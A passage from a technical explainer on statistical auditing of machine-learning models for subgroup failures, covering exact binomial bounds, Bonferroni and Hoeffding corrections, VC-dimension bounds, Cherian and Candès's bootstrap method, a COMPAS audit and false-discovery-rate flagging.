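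A pass is harder to interpret when the auditor searches for failures case by case. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, passing such an audit shows that the model has no failing subgroup only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one whenever one exists. The paper proves this only in the limit as the testing budget grows without bound. If the strategy is weak, the model may pass because the auditor missed a failing subgroup.

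The table sets out which conclusions each bound allows when the limit is 15%.

| Question | Bound | Permitted conclusion | Forbidden conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any subgroup fail? | Largest of the simultaneously valid lower bounds is 22% | Some subgroup's error is at least 22% | The subgroup with this bound is the worst one |
| Does any subgroup fail? | Largest of the simultaneously valid lower bounds is 6% | The audit has not proved a failure | Every subgroup is within the limit |
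| Is every subgroup within the limit? | Largest of the ordinary upper bounds is 12% | No subgroup in the family has an error above 12% | Subgroups outside the family are also within the limit |
| Is every subgroup within the limit? | Largest of the ordinary upper bounds is 29% | The audit has not proved adequacy | Some subgroup exceeds the limit |
| Which subgroups are within the limit? | Simultaneously valid upper bounds, some at or below 15% | Each of those subgroups is within the limit | The remaining subgroups exceed the limit |

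### Which error to guard against

The choice of bound determines who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an audit's null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to a burden of proof. An auditor who uses a lower bound presumes that the model is adequate and must prove otherwise. If the audit uses an upper bound instead, the model is presumed to fail, and its developer must provide evidence that it is adequate.

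A lower bound is useful to an auditor who expects the model's developer to dispute a bad result. The developer will probably object that the result was luck, or that the auditor searched until something turned up. A simultaneously valid lower bound accounts for both. It also keeps small, noisy groups from dominating the findings. Two mistakes among four people give an observed error of 50% but an ordinary 95% lower bound of only about 10%, while 60 mistakes among 200 people give an observed error of 30% and a lower bound of about 25%. An auditor who ranked these groups by observed error would investigate the group of four first.

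The same property is a weakness if the small group really is badly served. A lower bound resolves every uncertainty in the developer's favour, including uncertainty that exists because nobody collected enough data. A developer who expects only this kind of audit has no reason to gather more examples from rare groups, since a larger sample can only make a real failure easier to prove. An upper bound reverses the incentive, because a poorly sampled group then blocks approval. Huang and Hooker favour putting the burden of proof on the firm in regulatory audits. The case for this is strongest before deployment, when a missed failure could injure people and a false alarm would mean a delay and more testing.

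Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Cherian and Candès consider a false accusation less serious than a false certificate of fairness, so they allow a proportion of their accusations to be wrong but require all their certificates to hold simultaneously. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue that the answer depends on the audit's purpose. A formal finding of a violation can harm the organization accused, so their certification test limits false findings to 5% in large samples and gives a lower bound on the disparity. For early warning, where a missed problem may do more harm than an extra alert, they offer more sensitive screening tests. With the settings in their simulations, the more powerful screening test raises an alert in about 12.6% of large samples when the disparity is exactly at the tolerated level, which is still acceptable. They warn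 against treating such an alert as a certificate of violation.

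## Exact bounds for a fixed list of subgroups, and the data they need

Most of the bounds quoted so far, such as the 11% for ten mistakes in 50, come from a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly, so its guarantee holds at every sample size. With a simple correction, the method also covers any list of subgroups the auditor fixes in advance.

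### One subgroup

Suppose the model makes 15 mistakes on the 50 items in one of the hypothetical audit's twenty subgroups, an observed error rate of 30%. To find a lower bound, the auditor calculates the probability of 15 or more mistakes under each possible true error rate. This probability is only 0.5% if the true rate is 15%, and about a quarter if the true rate is 25%. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which the probability reaches 5%, which is 19.5%. The upper bound is the rate at which the probability of 15 or fewer mistakes falls to 5%, which is 42.4%.

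In general, for k mistakes in n items and an error probability α, the bounds L and U solve

P(k or more mistakes, if the true error is L) = α

P(k or fewer mistakes, if the true error is U) = α.

L is zero if there are no mistakes, and U is 100% if every item is a mistake. L is the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and U is the 1 − α quantile of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k (Li and Yu, 2026, *Certify, Report, or Refuse*). Most statistical software computes both.

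*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that the lower bound is valid. For a given true error rate, let x be the smallest number of mistakes such that the chance of making x or more is below 5%. In the earlier calculation, with a true error rate of 10% and 50 items, x was ten. The lower bound exceeds the true rate only if the model makes at least x mistakes, so it does so less than 5% of the time.

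When an audit draws its sample from the whole population, the number of members from each subgroup is also random. For any given number, those members are a random sample of the subgroup, so the bound has at least 95% confidence for each possible number and therefore overall.

The textbook alternative subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed error rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which gives a good approximation only in large samples. In simulated evaluations of language models with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 92.5% of the time. The intervals are less reliable for small subgroups. If a model is wrong on all three of a subgroup's items, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100%.

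### A list of K subgroups

To make the bounds simultaneously valid, the auditor can use the Bonferroni correction. Write δ for the error probability that the auditor allows for the whole audit, here 5%, and K for the number of subgroups. The auditor computes each exact bound with α = δ/K. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(some bound is wrong) ≤ K × (δ/K) = δ.

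This holds even if the subgroups overlap. For twenty subgroups, each bound has an error probability of 0.25%, or 99.75% confidence. An auditor who wants lower and upper bounds to hold together has 40 bounds, and divides the total error probability by 40. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) combines the same two tools to measure privacy leaks, where an estimate depends on several error rates.

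With the correction, the lower bound for 15 mistakes in 50 falls from 19.5% to 13.9%. If the auditor tolerates an error of up to 15%, they could prove a failure with the uncorrected bound but not with the corrected one. With 16 mistakes, the corrected bound would also exceed 15%. When the subgroups are disjoint and their counts independent, as here, the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the ideal error probability for each bound would be 0.256% instead of 0.25%. When subgroups overlap heavily, it can be much stricter than necessary, and bootstrap methods can partly fix this.

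The auditor can divide the 5% unequally, as long as they fix the division before seeing the results. An auditor who already suspects one subgroup could give it 2.5% and split the rest among the other nineteen. The lower bound for 15 mistakes in 50 would then be about 17.9%, high enough to prove a failure, but the bounds for the other subgroups would be weaker. deVadoss similarly proposes that regulators set one error probability for a whole firm and let the firm divide it among its AI deployments.

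### A simpler formula

Hoeffding's inequality gives weaker bounds that are easier to calculate. Write n_G for the number of audit items in subgroup G. The chance that the observed rate exceeds the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2 n_G t²). Setting this equal to δ/K and solving for t gives a lower bound for every subgroup on the list:

L(G) = ê(G) − √( ln(K/δ) / (2 n_G) ).

Adding the square root instead of subtracting it gives the upper bound. The formula also works for losses between 0 and 1 that aren't simply right or wrong. These are the results for the subgroup with 15 mistakes in 50 items:

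| Bound | One subgroup, chosen in advance | One of 20 subgroups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lower bound | 19.5% | 13.9% |
| Hoeffding lower bound | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Exact upper bound | 42.4% | 50.6% |
| Hoeffding upper bound | 47.3% | 54.5% |

Hoeffding's formula requires more data than necessary because its margin is the same for every observed error rate, although rates near 0% or 100% vary much less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. This matters most for an auditor who wants to confirm that a good model has a low error rate. To show at 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, the exact method requires 59 items with no mistakes, while Hoeffding's formula requires 600.

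*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an attempt to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, at 90% confidence, for each of eight kinds of user request. The largest kind had 167 examples and the others had between 32 and 78. Hoeffding's bound needed about 120 examples to test a single setting of the system, and about 350 with a correction for testing many settings. Only the largest kind received a guarantee. It came from a different inequality, which is tighter when variance is low, and it required the system to decline about 40% of those requests.

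The formula is still useful for planning. The margin shrinks with the square root of the subgroup's sample size and grows very slowly with the length of the list. For a subgroup with 500 items, the margin is 5.5 percentage points if the auditor examines only that subgroup and 7.7 points if it is one of twenty on the list.

### How little data can prove a failure

If a model is wrong on all three items from a subgroup chosen in advance, the exact lower bound L on its error rate solves L³ = 0.05, so L is 36.8%. Three items are therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate exceeds a limit of 15%. With a list of twenty subgroups, the equation becomes L³ = 0.0025 and the bound falls to 13.6%, just below the limit. If the model were wrong on four items out of four, the bound would be 22.4%.

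Samples this small reveal only extreme failures, and do so unreliably. A model with a 50% error rate on the subgroup would get all three items wrong only one time in eight. With 50 items and a true error rate of 30%, the auditor has a 78% chance of proving that the rate exceeds 15% if the subgroup was chosen in advance, but only a 43% chance if it is one of twenty. In simulations, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap of 15 percentage points in subgroups of different sizes. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120.

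When a subgroup is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking for other kinds of evidence, such as the features the model uses and how they relate to group membership.

### How much data adequacy needs

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a subgroup's error is below a limit t, and the model makes no mistakes on n of its members. The exact upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), so the auditor needs

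n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − t).

For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, this gives 59 items with no mistakes. One mistake raises the requirement to 93, and two raise it to 124. With no mistakes, the number is roughly 3/t for a limit t, so stricter limits require more items. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that showing a detector of AI-written text falsely flags fewer than 0.1% of human documents requires testing it on at least 2,995 of them with no false alarms.

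A more sophisticated audit can't do much better. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* considers an auditor who wants to show that a set of N discarded documents contains fewer than m relevant ones. When the set contains none, any audit must inspect on the order of N/m documents to show this reliably, even if it chooses each document based on earlier results.

These figures are counts of subgroup members. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of about 5,900 would contain 59 members on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer. An auditor needs about 7,200 random draws for a 95% chance of finding at least 59.

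An auditor can claim that every subgroup's error rate is below 5% without correcting for the number of subgroups, but each subgroup still needs its own 59 error-free items. If the auditor instead wants to certify whichever subgroups pass, the correction raises the requirement to 117 error-free items per subgroup for a list of twenty subgroups, 194 for a thousand and 328 for a million.

For example, Li and Yu audited a system that uses skin images to recommend what to do about a lesion. Its most serious error is to send a patient with melanoma or squamous-cell carcinoma to routine follow-up. For one decision rule, the test data contained no such error among 42 squamous-cell cases, but the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, so Li and Yu refused to certify a rate below 5% for this cancer. They did certify this for melanoma, which had 302 cases, and for the two cancers combined.

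Much of that 21.6% comes from the correction, which had to cover about 1,350 tests because Li and Yu also compared many candidate decision rules. Without any correction, the bound would have been 6.9%, which is still too high. With the same correction, Hoeffding's bound would have been 34.8%. Comparing fewer decision rules can help more than refining the formula. A second dataset, of chest X-rays, had 366 severe cases, but certifying an error rate below 1% required at least 1,233 when auditing the full set of rules and 459 when auditing one rule.

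### deVadoss's price for a subgroup guarantee

deVadoss turns these calculations into a general proposition about the price of protecting a subgroup. Let m be the subgroup's mass and n* the number of its members needed to certify an acceptable error rate with a chosen probability. A random audit of n cases contains nm members on average, so a guarantee for the subgroup requires a total audit of at least about n*/m cases. Halving the subgroup's mass doubles the price.

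The proposition also shows when an overall audit can miss the failure. If the subgroup fails at rate p and everyone else fails at a lower rate q, the overall rate stays below the limit t whenever the subgroup's mass m is less than (t − q)/(p − q). In deVadoss's earlier example, with failure rates of 15% and 2% and a limit of 5%, this threshold is about 23%. deVadoss's synthetic study varies the subgroup's mass. It requires 97.5% confidence and an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable subgroup, which gives n* = 312.

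| Subgroup's mass | Chance that an overall audit of 400 cases passes the system | Random cases needed for a subgroup guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 80% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4% | 1,560 |

The figure of 31,200 is more than five times the 5,900 above, mainly because deVadoss requires that a good subgroup usually pass. With 59 items, a subgroup with a true error of 2% would have no mistakes, and so pass, only 30% of the time. deVadoss concludes that an ordinary overall audit provides no evidence about a small subgroup. In an audit of 400 cases, a subgroup with a mass of 10% has about 40 members, but certifying an error below 5% at 97.5% confidence takes at least 72, even with no mistakes.

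The study calculates its results from assumed error rates, not rates measured on a real system. These assumptions strongly affect n*, but not the 1/m factor, which follows from random sampling. If an acceptable subgroup failed on 4% of tasks instead of 2%, n* would be about 3,500, and a subgroup with a mass of 1% would need about 350,000 random cases.

### Sampling each subgroup separately

An auditor who knows which cases belong to a subgroup before labelling them can avoid most of this extra labelling. Stratified sampling divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses a version that draws the same number of cases from every stratum, whatever its size in the population.

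Suppose one of twenty subgroups makes up 1% of the population and the others share the rest equally. Random sampling takes about 5,900 labels to find 59 members of the smallest subgroup. Stratified sampling takes 59 labels from each subgroup, or 1,180 in total. The auditor may still have to check subgroup membership in about 5,900 records to find those 59 members, but reading a recorded age or sex is usually much cheaper than obtaining a correct diagnosis.

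deVadoss's proposition keeps the 1/m factor even for what it calls a stratified audit of many subgroups. That is right if the auditor has to find members through random draws and pays for every draw. If the auditor can draw directly from each subgroup, or pays only for labels, the factor disappears.

To estimate the overall error from a stratified sample, the auditor has to weight each stratum's observed error rate by its share of the population, rather than use the share of mistakes in the whole sample. A similar problem arises when subgroups overlap, because if the auditor has sampled older people heavily, the women in the sample are not a random sample of women. One solution is to use combinations, such as older women and younger men, as strata and weight them when estimating the error of a broader group.

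The binomial distribution is also not exact for a broader group that combines several strata, because the number of items from each stratum is fixed and their error rates differ. Li and Yu use Hoeffding's 1956 theorem to show that decisions based on the binomial bounds remain valid if the count needed to pass is at least one mistake away from the number expected at the limit. Their guarantee applies to the mixture of strata in the sample, which may differ from the mixture in the population.

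### Infinite families and VC dimension

Some natural families of subgroups are infinite, such as "everyone between ages a and b" when age is a continuous variable. For these families, ln K is infinite and the Bonferroni correction gives no bound. But most of these intervals can't be distinguished using a sample of 1,000 people, because two intervals that contain the same people in the sample have the same observed error. If all 1,000 people have different ages, the intervals can produce only 500,501 different selections, counting the empty one, while an unrestricted family could produce 2^1000.

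The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this limit on a family's flexibility. It is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Intervals can do this with two points, since one interval contains neither point, another only the first, another only the second, and another both. They can't do it with three, because an interval that contains the youngest and the oldest person also contains the one in between, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

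A family with VC dimension d can select at most about (2.72 n/d)^d different subsets of n points. The logarithm of that number, d × (1 + ln(n/d)), replaces ln K. For intervals and 1,000 people it is about 14.4, compared with 3.0 for a list of twenty subgroups and 693 for all possible subsets.

Tosh and Hsu prove a bound of this kind for subgroup errors. Let S be the largest number of selections that the family can make from 2n points. For one fixed model, scored as right or wrong, their theorem implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every subgroup in the family satisfies

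|e(G) − ê(G)| ≤ 9 √( D / n_G ), where D = 2 ln(3S) + ln(8/δ).

The theorem uses 2n points because the proof compares the audit sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Tosh and Hsu also give a form that is tighter when the observed error is low.

The constants make the bound impractical for most audits. For intervals and a sample of 1,000, D is about 36, and an auditor could not use the theorem to prove a failure even if the model were wrong on every item. A subgroup that contains half of the sample and has an observed error of 30% needs about 100,000 members to bring the margin down to ten percentage points, even with the better of the two forms. If the auditor had chosen that one subgroup in advance, 150 members would be enough under Hoeffding's formula.

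Such results often have loose constants. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) compares a Hoeffding margin for one fixed classifier with a VC margin that covers a whole class of classifiers, and calls the VC margin intentionally conservative in small samples. With 1,000 examples, its formulas give a Hoeffding margin of 3.9 percentage points and, for a class with VC dimension 2, a VC margin of 40 points.

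A newer theorem improves on Tosh and Hsu's bound in one respect. For a single fixed model, the result that Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, derive has a margin of

C √( ( d × (1 + ln(1/P(G))) + ln(4/δ) ) / ( n P(G) ) ).

The logarithm now depends on the subgroup's mass instead of the sample size, so the penalty for flexibility no longer grows with the sample. But Sun and colleagues prove that a constant C exists without giving its value, so an auditor can't compute a bound from the formula.

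For an actual audit, a finite family is usually better. If the auditor fixes 51 possible endpoints in advance, there are 1,275 intervals, the same number as in Cherian and Candès's example. The Bonferroni correction then applies, and Hoeffding's formula gives a ten-point margin for an interval with about 510 members. The auditor can no longer make claims about intervals with other endpoints, but these differ little from the listed ones if the endpoints are close together. VC theory is still useful for showing that a guarantee over an infinite family is possible and how the amount of data it requires grows.

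### What a richer family gains and costs

A short list of subgroups can miss a severe failure. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive result to all Black men and white women and nobody else. Men, women, Black people and white people all receive positive results 50% of the time, so a list of those four subgroups shows no disparity. Adding the four combinations of race and gender reveals rates of 0% and 100%.

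But each subgroup added to the list loosens the bounds for all the others. Whether this matters depends on how severe the failure is. With 15 mistakes in 50 items, the exact method can prove that a subgroup's error exceeds 15% only if the list has nine subgroups or fewer. With 25 mistakes in 50, it can do so with a list of about 7.5 million. An auditor looking for severe failures can therefore use a very long list, while one looking for moderate failures should keep the list short or collect more data.

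Small subgroups usually increase the required sample more than a large number of subgroups does. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, each making up about 0.1% of the population if they are equally common. To certify that a given combination has an error below 5%, the auditor needs 194 error-free members after correcting for all 1,024, roughly three times the 59 needed for a single subgroup. Finding those 194 by random sampling takes about 200,000 draws, because only about one draw in a thousand belongs to that combination.

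Kearns and colleagues point out that data proportional to d is enough to estimate averages for 2^d subgroups. This is consistent with the figure of 200,000 because their measure of unfairness multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its mass. When a subgroup's mass is 1%, an error of one percentage point in that product becomes an error of 100 points in the disparity. The auditor can include many small subgroups with little data because the measure gives them little weight, but a severe failure in a subgroup of that size can therefore count as a small violation.

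## Bootstrap bounds for large and overlapping families

The Bonferroni correction ignores overlap between subgroups. Suppose an auditor lists the same subgroup twenty times under slightly different definitions. The twenty observed error rates rise and fall together, so there is effectively only one chance to be wrong. For 95% confidence overall, Bonferroni still requires 99.75% confidence for each bound. In a large sample, that puts each lower bound about 2.8 standard errors below the observed rate, when 1.6 would have been enough. The bootstrap avoids this extra margin by estimating from the data how closely the observed rates move together.

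### How the bootstrap works

To correct for a search over many subgroups, the auditor needs to know how far the observed error rates can exceed the true ones. The auditor could repeat the audit thousands of times, record the largest gap across subgroups each time, and subtract the 95th percentile of those gaps from every observed rate as a safe correction. But each repetition would need fresh labels, and computing the gaps would require the true rates, which are unknown.

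The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the fresh samples with resamples. From an audit sample of 1,000 examples, a computer draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples turn up several times, and about 37% don't turn up at all. The resample is treated as a new audit of a population made up of the original sample. The "true" rates in this population are the observed rates, so the computer can calculate every gap.

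Each resampled example keeps all its subgroup memberships, so two subgroups with mostly the same members have similar error rates in every resample. The largest gap across the family is therefore smaller than it would be for unrelated subgroups.

### The disparity and its estimate

Cherian and Candès apply the bootstrap to a quantity they call the disparity,

ε(G) = E[ L | member of G ] − θ,

where L is a loss or another measure of performance and θ is a target. If L is the 0-1 loss and the target is zero, ε(G) is the subgroup error e(G). If the target is the average error in the population, ε(G) measures how much worse the model does on G than on people in general. The estimate ε̂(G) is the average of L among the members of G in the sample, minus the target. When the auditor has to estimate the target too, the method recalculates it in every resample, so that the bounds allow for its uncertainty.

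The method produces lower bounds on ε(G), and a change of sign gives upper bounds.

### Why the largest raw deviation fails

An auditor could bootstrap the largest value of ε̂(G) − ε(G) over the family and subtract its 95% quantile from every estimate, but this fails when the family contains very small subgroups. A subgroup with one member in the sample has an observed error of either 0% or 100%, whatever its true error. A larger sample doesn't help if the family is rich enough to contain still smaller subgroups, such as ever narrower age ranges. The distribution of the largest deviation then doesn't stabilize as the sample grows, and the bootstrap can't estimate it. Even if it could, the auditor would have to subtract the same large margin from every subgroup's estimate, including those for subgroups with half the sample.

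Cherian and Candès deal with this by weighting each deviation by the subgroup's mass. Write P(G) for the true mass and Pₙ(G) for the share of the sample that belongs to G. They consider the largest value of

P(G) × Pₙ(G) × ( ε̂(G) − ε(G) ).

Multiplying by the mass twice cancels two denominators. The observed error is the number of mistakes in G divided by the number of its members in the sample, and the true error is a similar ratio in the population. Multiplying by both masses leaves only averages over the whole sample and the whole population, which are stable even when G is tiny.

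The first version of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a resample of the same size as the audit sample.
2. For every subgroup, calculate its share of the resample, P\*(G), and its disparity there, ε\*(G).
3. Record the largest value of Pₙ(G) × P\*(G) × ( ε\*(G) − ε̂(G) ).
4. Repeat many times (500 in the paper's experiments), and let t\* be the value that a share 1 − α of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

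The lower bound for each subgroup is then

ε̂(G) − t\* / Pₙ(G)².

All the bounds hold simultaneously if Pₙ(G)² × ( ε̂(G) − ε(G) ) is at most t\* for every subgroup G. In a large sample, Pₙ(G) is close to P(G), so this is nearly the same event that the bootstrap calibrated to have probability 1 − α.

### The rescaled bound

The first version is valid in large samples but useless for small subgroups, because the margin grows with the square of 1/Pₙ(G). An ordinary confidence bound for one subgroup has a margin that grows only with the square root. Cherian and Candès therefore divide each deviation by a scaling factor ŝ(G) before taking the maximum. The bound becomes

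ε̂(G) − t\* × ŝ(G) / Pₙ(G)²,

with t\* recalculated for the scaled deviations. Ideally ŝ(G) would be P(G)^(3/2) times the standard deviation of the loss in G, which would restore the square root. But dividing by a number that is nearly zero, or badly estimated, would bring back the trouble with tiny subgroups. They use

ŝ(G) = max{ Pₙ(G), p\* }^(3/2) × ( Pₙ(G) × σ̂(G) + w₀ × σ̂ ) / ( Pₙ(G) + w₀ ).

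The threshold p\* keeps the first factor from falling too low. The second factor is a weighted average of σ̂(G), the standard deviation estimated for the subgroup, and σ̂, the standard deviation estimated for the whole sample. The auditor chooses the weight w₀, and a larger value moves the average closer to σ̂. Cherian and Candès found that estimating a separate standard deviation for each subgroup can make the bounds less reliable in finite samples, so they normally recommend an infinite w₀, which uses only σ̂.

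With that choice and p\* = 1%, the formulas give these margins, relative to the margin for a subgroup with a quarter of the sample:

| Subgroup's share of the sample | First version | Rescaled version | Ordinary bound for one subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 39 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 625 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | 20 | 7.1 |

The rescaled margins grow at the ordinary rate above the threshold and much faster below it, although the auditor can still get a bound on any subgroup in the family. Despite this improvement, the first version gives tighter bounds for the very largest subgroups.

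### What the theorem guarantees

Cherian and Candès prove that for either version

P( every lower bound is at or below its ε(G) ) → 1 − α as the sample grows.

The audit sample must consist of independent random draws from the population. The loss must be bounded, as the 0-1 loss is, and the family must have finite VC dimension, as intervals and rectangles do. If the family is finite, the loss only needs finite variance. The loss, measured against the target, must also vary within at least one subgroup, and any estimate of the target must behave like an average in large samples.

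The bootstrap bound's coverage converges to exactly 1 − α as the sample grows, whatever the true error rates are and however the subgroups overlap. Bonferroni and VC bounds usually have coverage above 1 − α because their margins are wider. But their coverage is at least 1 − α at every sample size, while the bootstrap theorem doesn't specify how large a sample is needed for coverage close to the limit.

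### How often the bounds were right

The paper's main illustration uses conformal prediction ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time on average. Cherian and Candès tested them on synthetic data with one input variable between 0 and 5. Placing endpoints at every multiple of 0.1 gave 1,275 intervals. With an audit sample of 4,000 (the size given in their preprint), they could say with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. Both bounds limit how often the ranges miss the true value, so they are certificates of adequacy.

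In simulations, where the true coverage was known, they could also count how often all the bounds were correct at once. In one set of simulations, they fitted a straight line to 1,000 training points whose noise grew with the input, then audited the line's squared error on intervals of the input. The bounds were supposed to all be correct at once 90% of the time. Power here is the share of intervals with a true error below 0.5 that the bounds showed to be below 0.5.

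| Audit sample | All bounds correct, first version | All bounds correct, rescaled | Power, first version | Power, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 8% | 27% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 26% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Each coverage figure comes from 200 trials, so its standard error is about two points. The results for samples of 800 and 1,600 are consistent with 90% coverage, but the 81% for a sample of 200 is not. Cherian and Candès describe the gap at small sample sizes as "minimal", but a 19% failure rate is nearly twice the nominal 10%. An auditor with a few hundred examples has good reason to prefer an exact bound.

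For the prediction ranges, the rescaled bounds were all correct in 81.5% of trials with 100 examples and 91% with 1,600. Even with 1,600 examples, their power to prove coverage above 90% was only 5.5%. The ranges are built to cover 90% on average, so most intervals with coverage above 90% probably exceed it by too little for the audit to detect.

An auditor who needs only a yes or no for each subgroup can fix a threshold in advance and use a simpler version of the test, which weights by mass once instead of twice. For some infinite families, including the family of all intervals, a computer can then find the maximum without checking every subgroup. In the same simulations with 1,600 examples, this version certified 71% of the intervals that should have been certified. The hardest case was a model whose true error was close to the threshold on every interval, where the test issued at least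 one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 examples and 9.5% with 1,600, against a nominal rate of 10%.

Bounds over finite families take little time to compute. An audit of 1,275 intervals with 1,600 examples took less than seven seconds on a 2020 laptop. Infinite families are much harder because each resample requires a new search for the largest deviation.

Cherian and Candès get around this for one kind of infinite family by replacing subgroups with smooth weightings of the population. A weighting counts some people more than others, rather than including or excluding each one, and can represent how the population might change if the model were used in a new city. For weightings in a certain class of smooth functions, a standard matrix calculation replaces the search. With 1,000 examples, they obtained a lower bound of 84.0% on the coverage of the prediction ranges under a weighting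 that approximated three separate intervals. This was one of a set of bounds that hold for infinitely many weightings at once, with 90% confidence.

### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Cherian and Candès counted a score of 5 or more as "high-risk". From data on 2,525 high-risk defendants, they computed a lower bound of 1.87 percentage points on the racial difference in how often that label proved right. They chose the single subgroup in advance, so the bound needed no correction for searching over subgroups.

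Simultaneous bounds became necessary when defendants were divided by race, sex and age. For each of 58 subgroups, a 90% interval compared the share of defendants labeled high-risk who reoffended with the share among all white defendants labeled high-risk. The label tended to be right more often for younger men than for white defendants as a whole.

The result for false positives was less favourable. The audit flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every subgroup of people under 25 as having a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. Another search, for subgroups in which the high-risk label was right at least five points less often than average, flagged three: women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

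The number of subgroups in the false-positive audit is uncertain. Cherian and Candès's 2024 version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* gives 58 in a figure caption and 48 in the text. The count for the simultaneous intervals is 58.

### Flags and the false discovery rate

The flags in the COMPAS audit carry a weaker guarantee than the intervals. They control the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of

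(number of false flags) / (number of flags),

counted as zero when there are no flags. Cherian and Candès set the limit at 10%.

They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bommasani and colleagues also applied to hiring positions. The auditor first computes a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the subgroup's true disparity were exactly at the tolerated level. With m subgroups and a limit of α, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k subgroups. With 58 subgroups and a limit of 10%, a subgroup flagged alone must have a p-value of about 0.0017 or less. If ten subgroups are flagged, the largest of their p-values can be as high as about 0.017, whereas a Bonferroni correction at the same level would require all ten to be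 about 0.0017 or less.

This makes it easier to find many failures, but individual flags are less trustworthy. Suppose nine subgroups fail so badly that every audit flags them, and every audit also wrongly flags one more. The false discovery rate is 10%, which is within the limit, even though every audit contains a false flag. An auditor who picked one flag from the list, perhaps the one that looked worst, could not claim 90% confidence in it. The list also doesn't show how far each subgroup's error exceeds the tolerance, so it provides no lower bound on the worst-case error.

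If an audit limits the false discovery rate to 10% and issues at least one flag, it shows with 90% confidence that some subgroup exceeds the tolerance, but not which one. This follows because, if no subgroup exceeded the tolerance, every flag would be false and the false discovery rate would equal the probability of issuing any flag. That probability would therefore be at most 10%.

Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure works in large samples if the subgroups are disjoint or the measure is 0-1, provided that the target is known and no subgroup's mass or variance is close to zero. They tested it on California census data with 89 subgroups formed from age, race and gender, using samples of 100 to 3,200. Two of the three tasks did not meet the conditions, because one used an estimated target and the other used both an estimated target and squared error. Across 1,000 trials, the false discovery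 rate never exceeded 4.5%, against a limit of 10%. The rate was low because few subgroups had a disparity exactly at the tolerated level, where false flags are most likely.

### Empirical likelihood as an alternative

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes ELFA, a method that needs no resampling. To test a proposed set of disparities, one for each subgroup, ELFA reweights the n examples so that the weighted sample has exactly those disparities. Of the weights that do this, it chooses those with the largest product, which in this sense are closest to equal weights of 1/n. If even these are far from equal, the data fit the proposal badly.

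The test statistic is −2 times the logarithm of the product of n × (weight) over all examples. At the true disparities in m subgroups, it follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom in large samples. The joint confidence region contains the proposals whose statistic is below the 95% point of that distribution. A variant replaces the product with a sum of squared differences, which has a closed-form solution and is much faster to compute.

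The simulations used 2, 5 or 10 disjoint subgroups, samples of 2,000 to 8,000 and a nominal coverage of 95%. In 2,000 trials per setting, ELFA's coverage ranged from 93.7% to 95.5%, and the fast variant's from 91.0% to 95.2%. Coverage for Cherian and Candès's method without rescaling ranged from 89.4% to 93.3%.

The last result is puzzling because coverage did not improve with the sample size. With two subgroups and constant noise, it was 90.0% for a sample of 2,000 and 89.9% for 8,000, but under the theorem, it should converge to 95%. The simulations may have applied the one-sided critical value to deviations in both directions, which would explain coverage of about 90% in this case. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the comparison is weak evidence that the bootstrap itself is less accurate. It also doesn't cover the rescaled version, which Cherian and Candès recommend in practice.

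The methods differ more clearly in speed. With ten subgroups and 4,000 examples, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with ELFA and about two seconds with the fast variant. With ten subgroups and 400 examples, ELFA was slower than the bootstrap. These times appear to cover all 2,000 simulated audits. If so, one bootstrap audit took about 1.5 seconds, and speed matters more for simulations and very large families than for a single audit.

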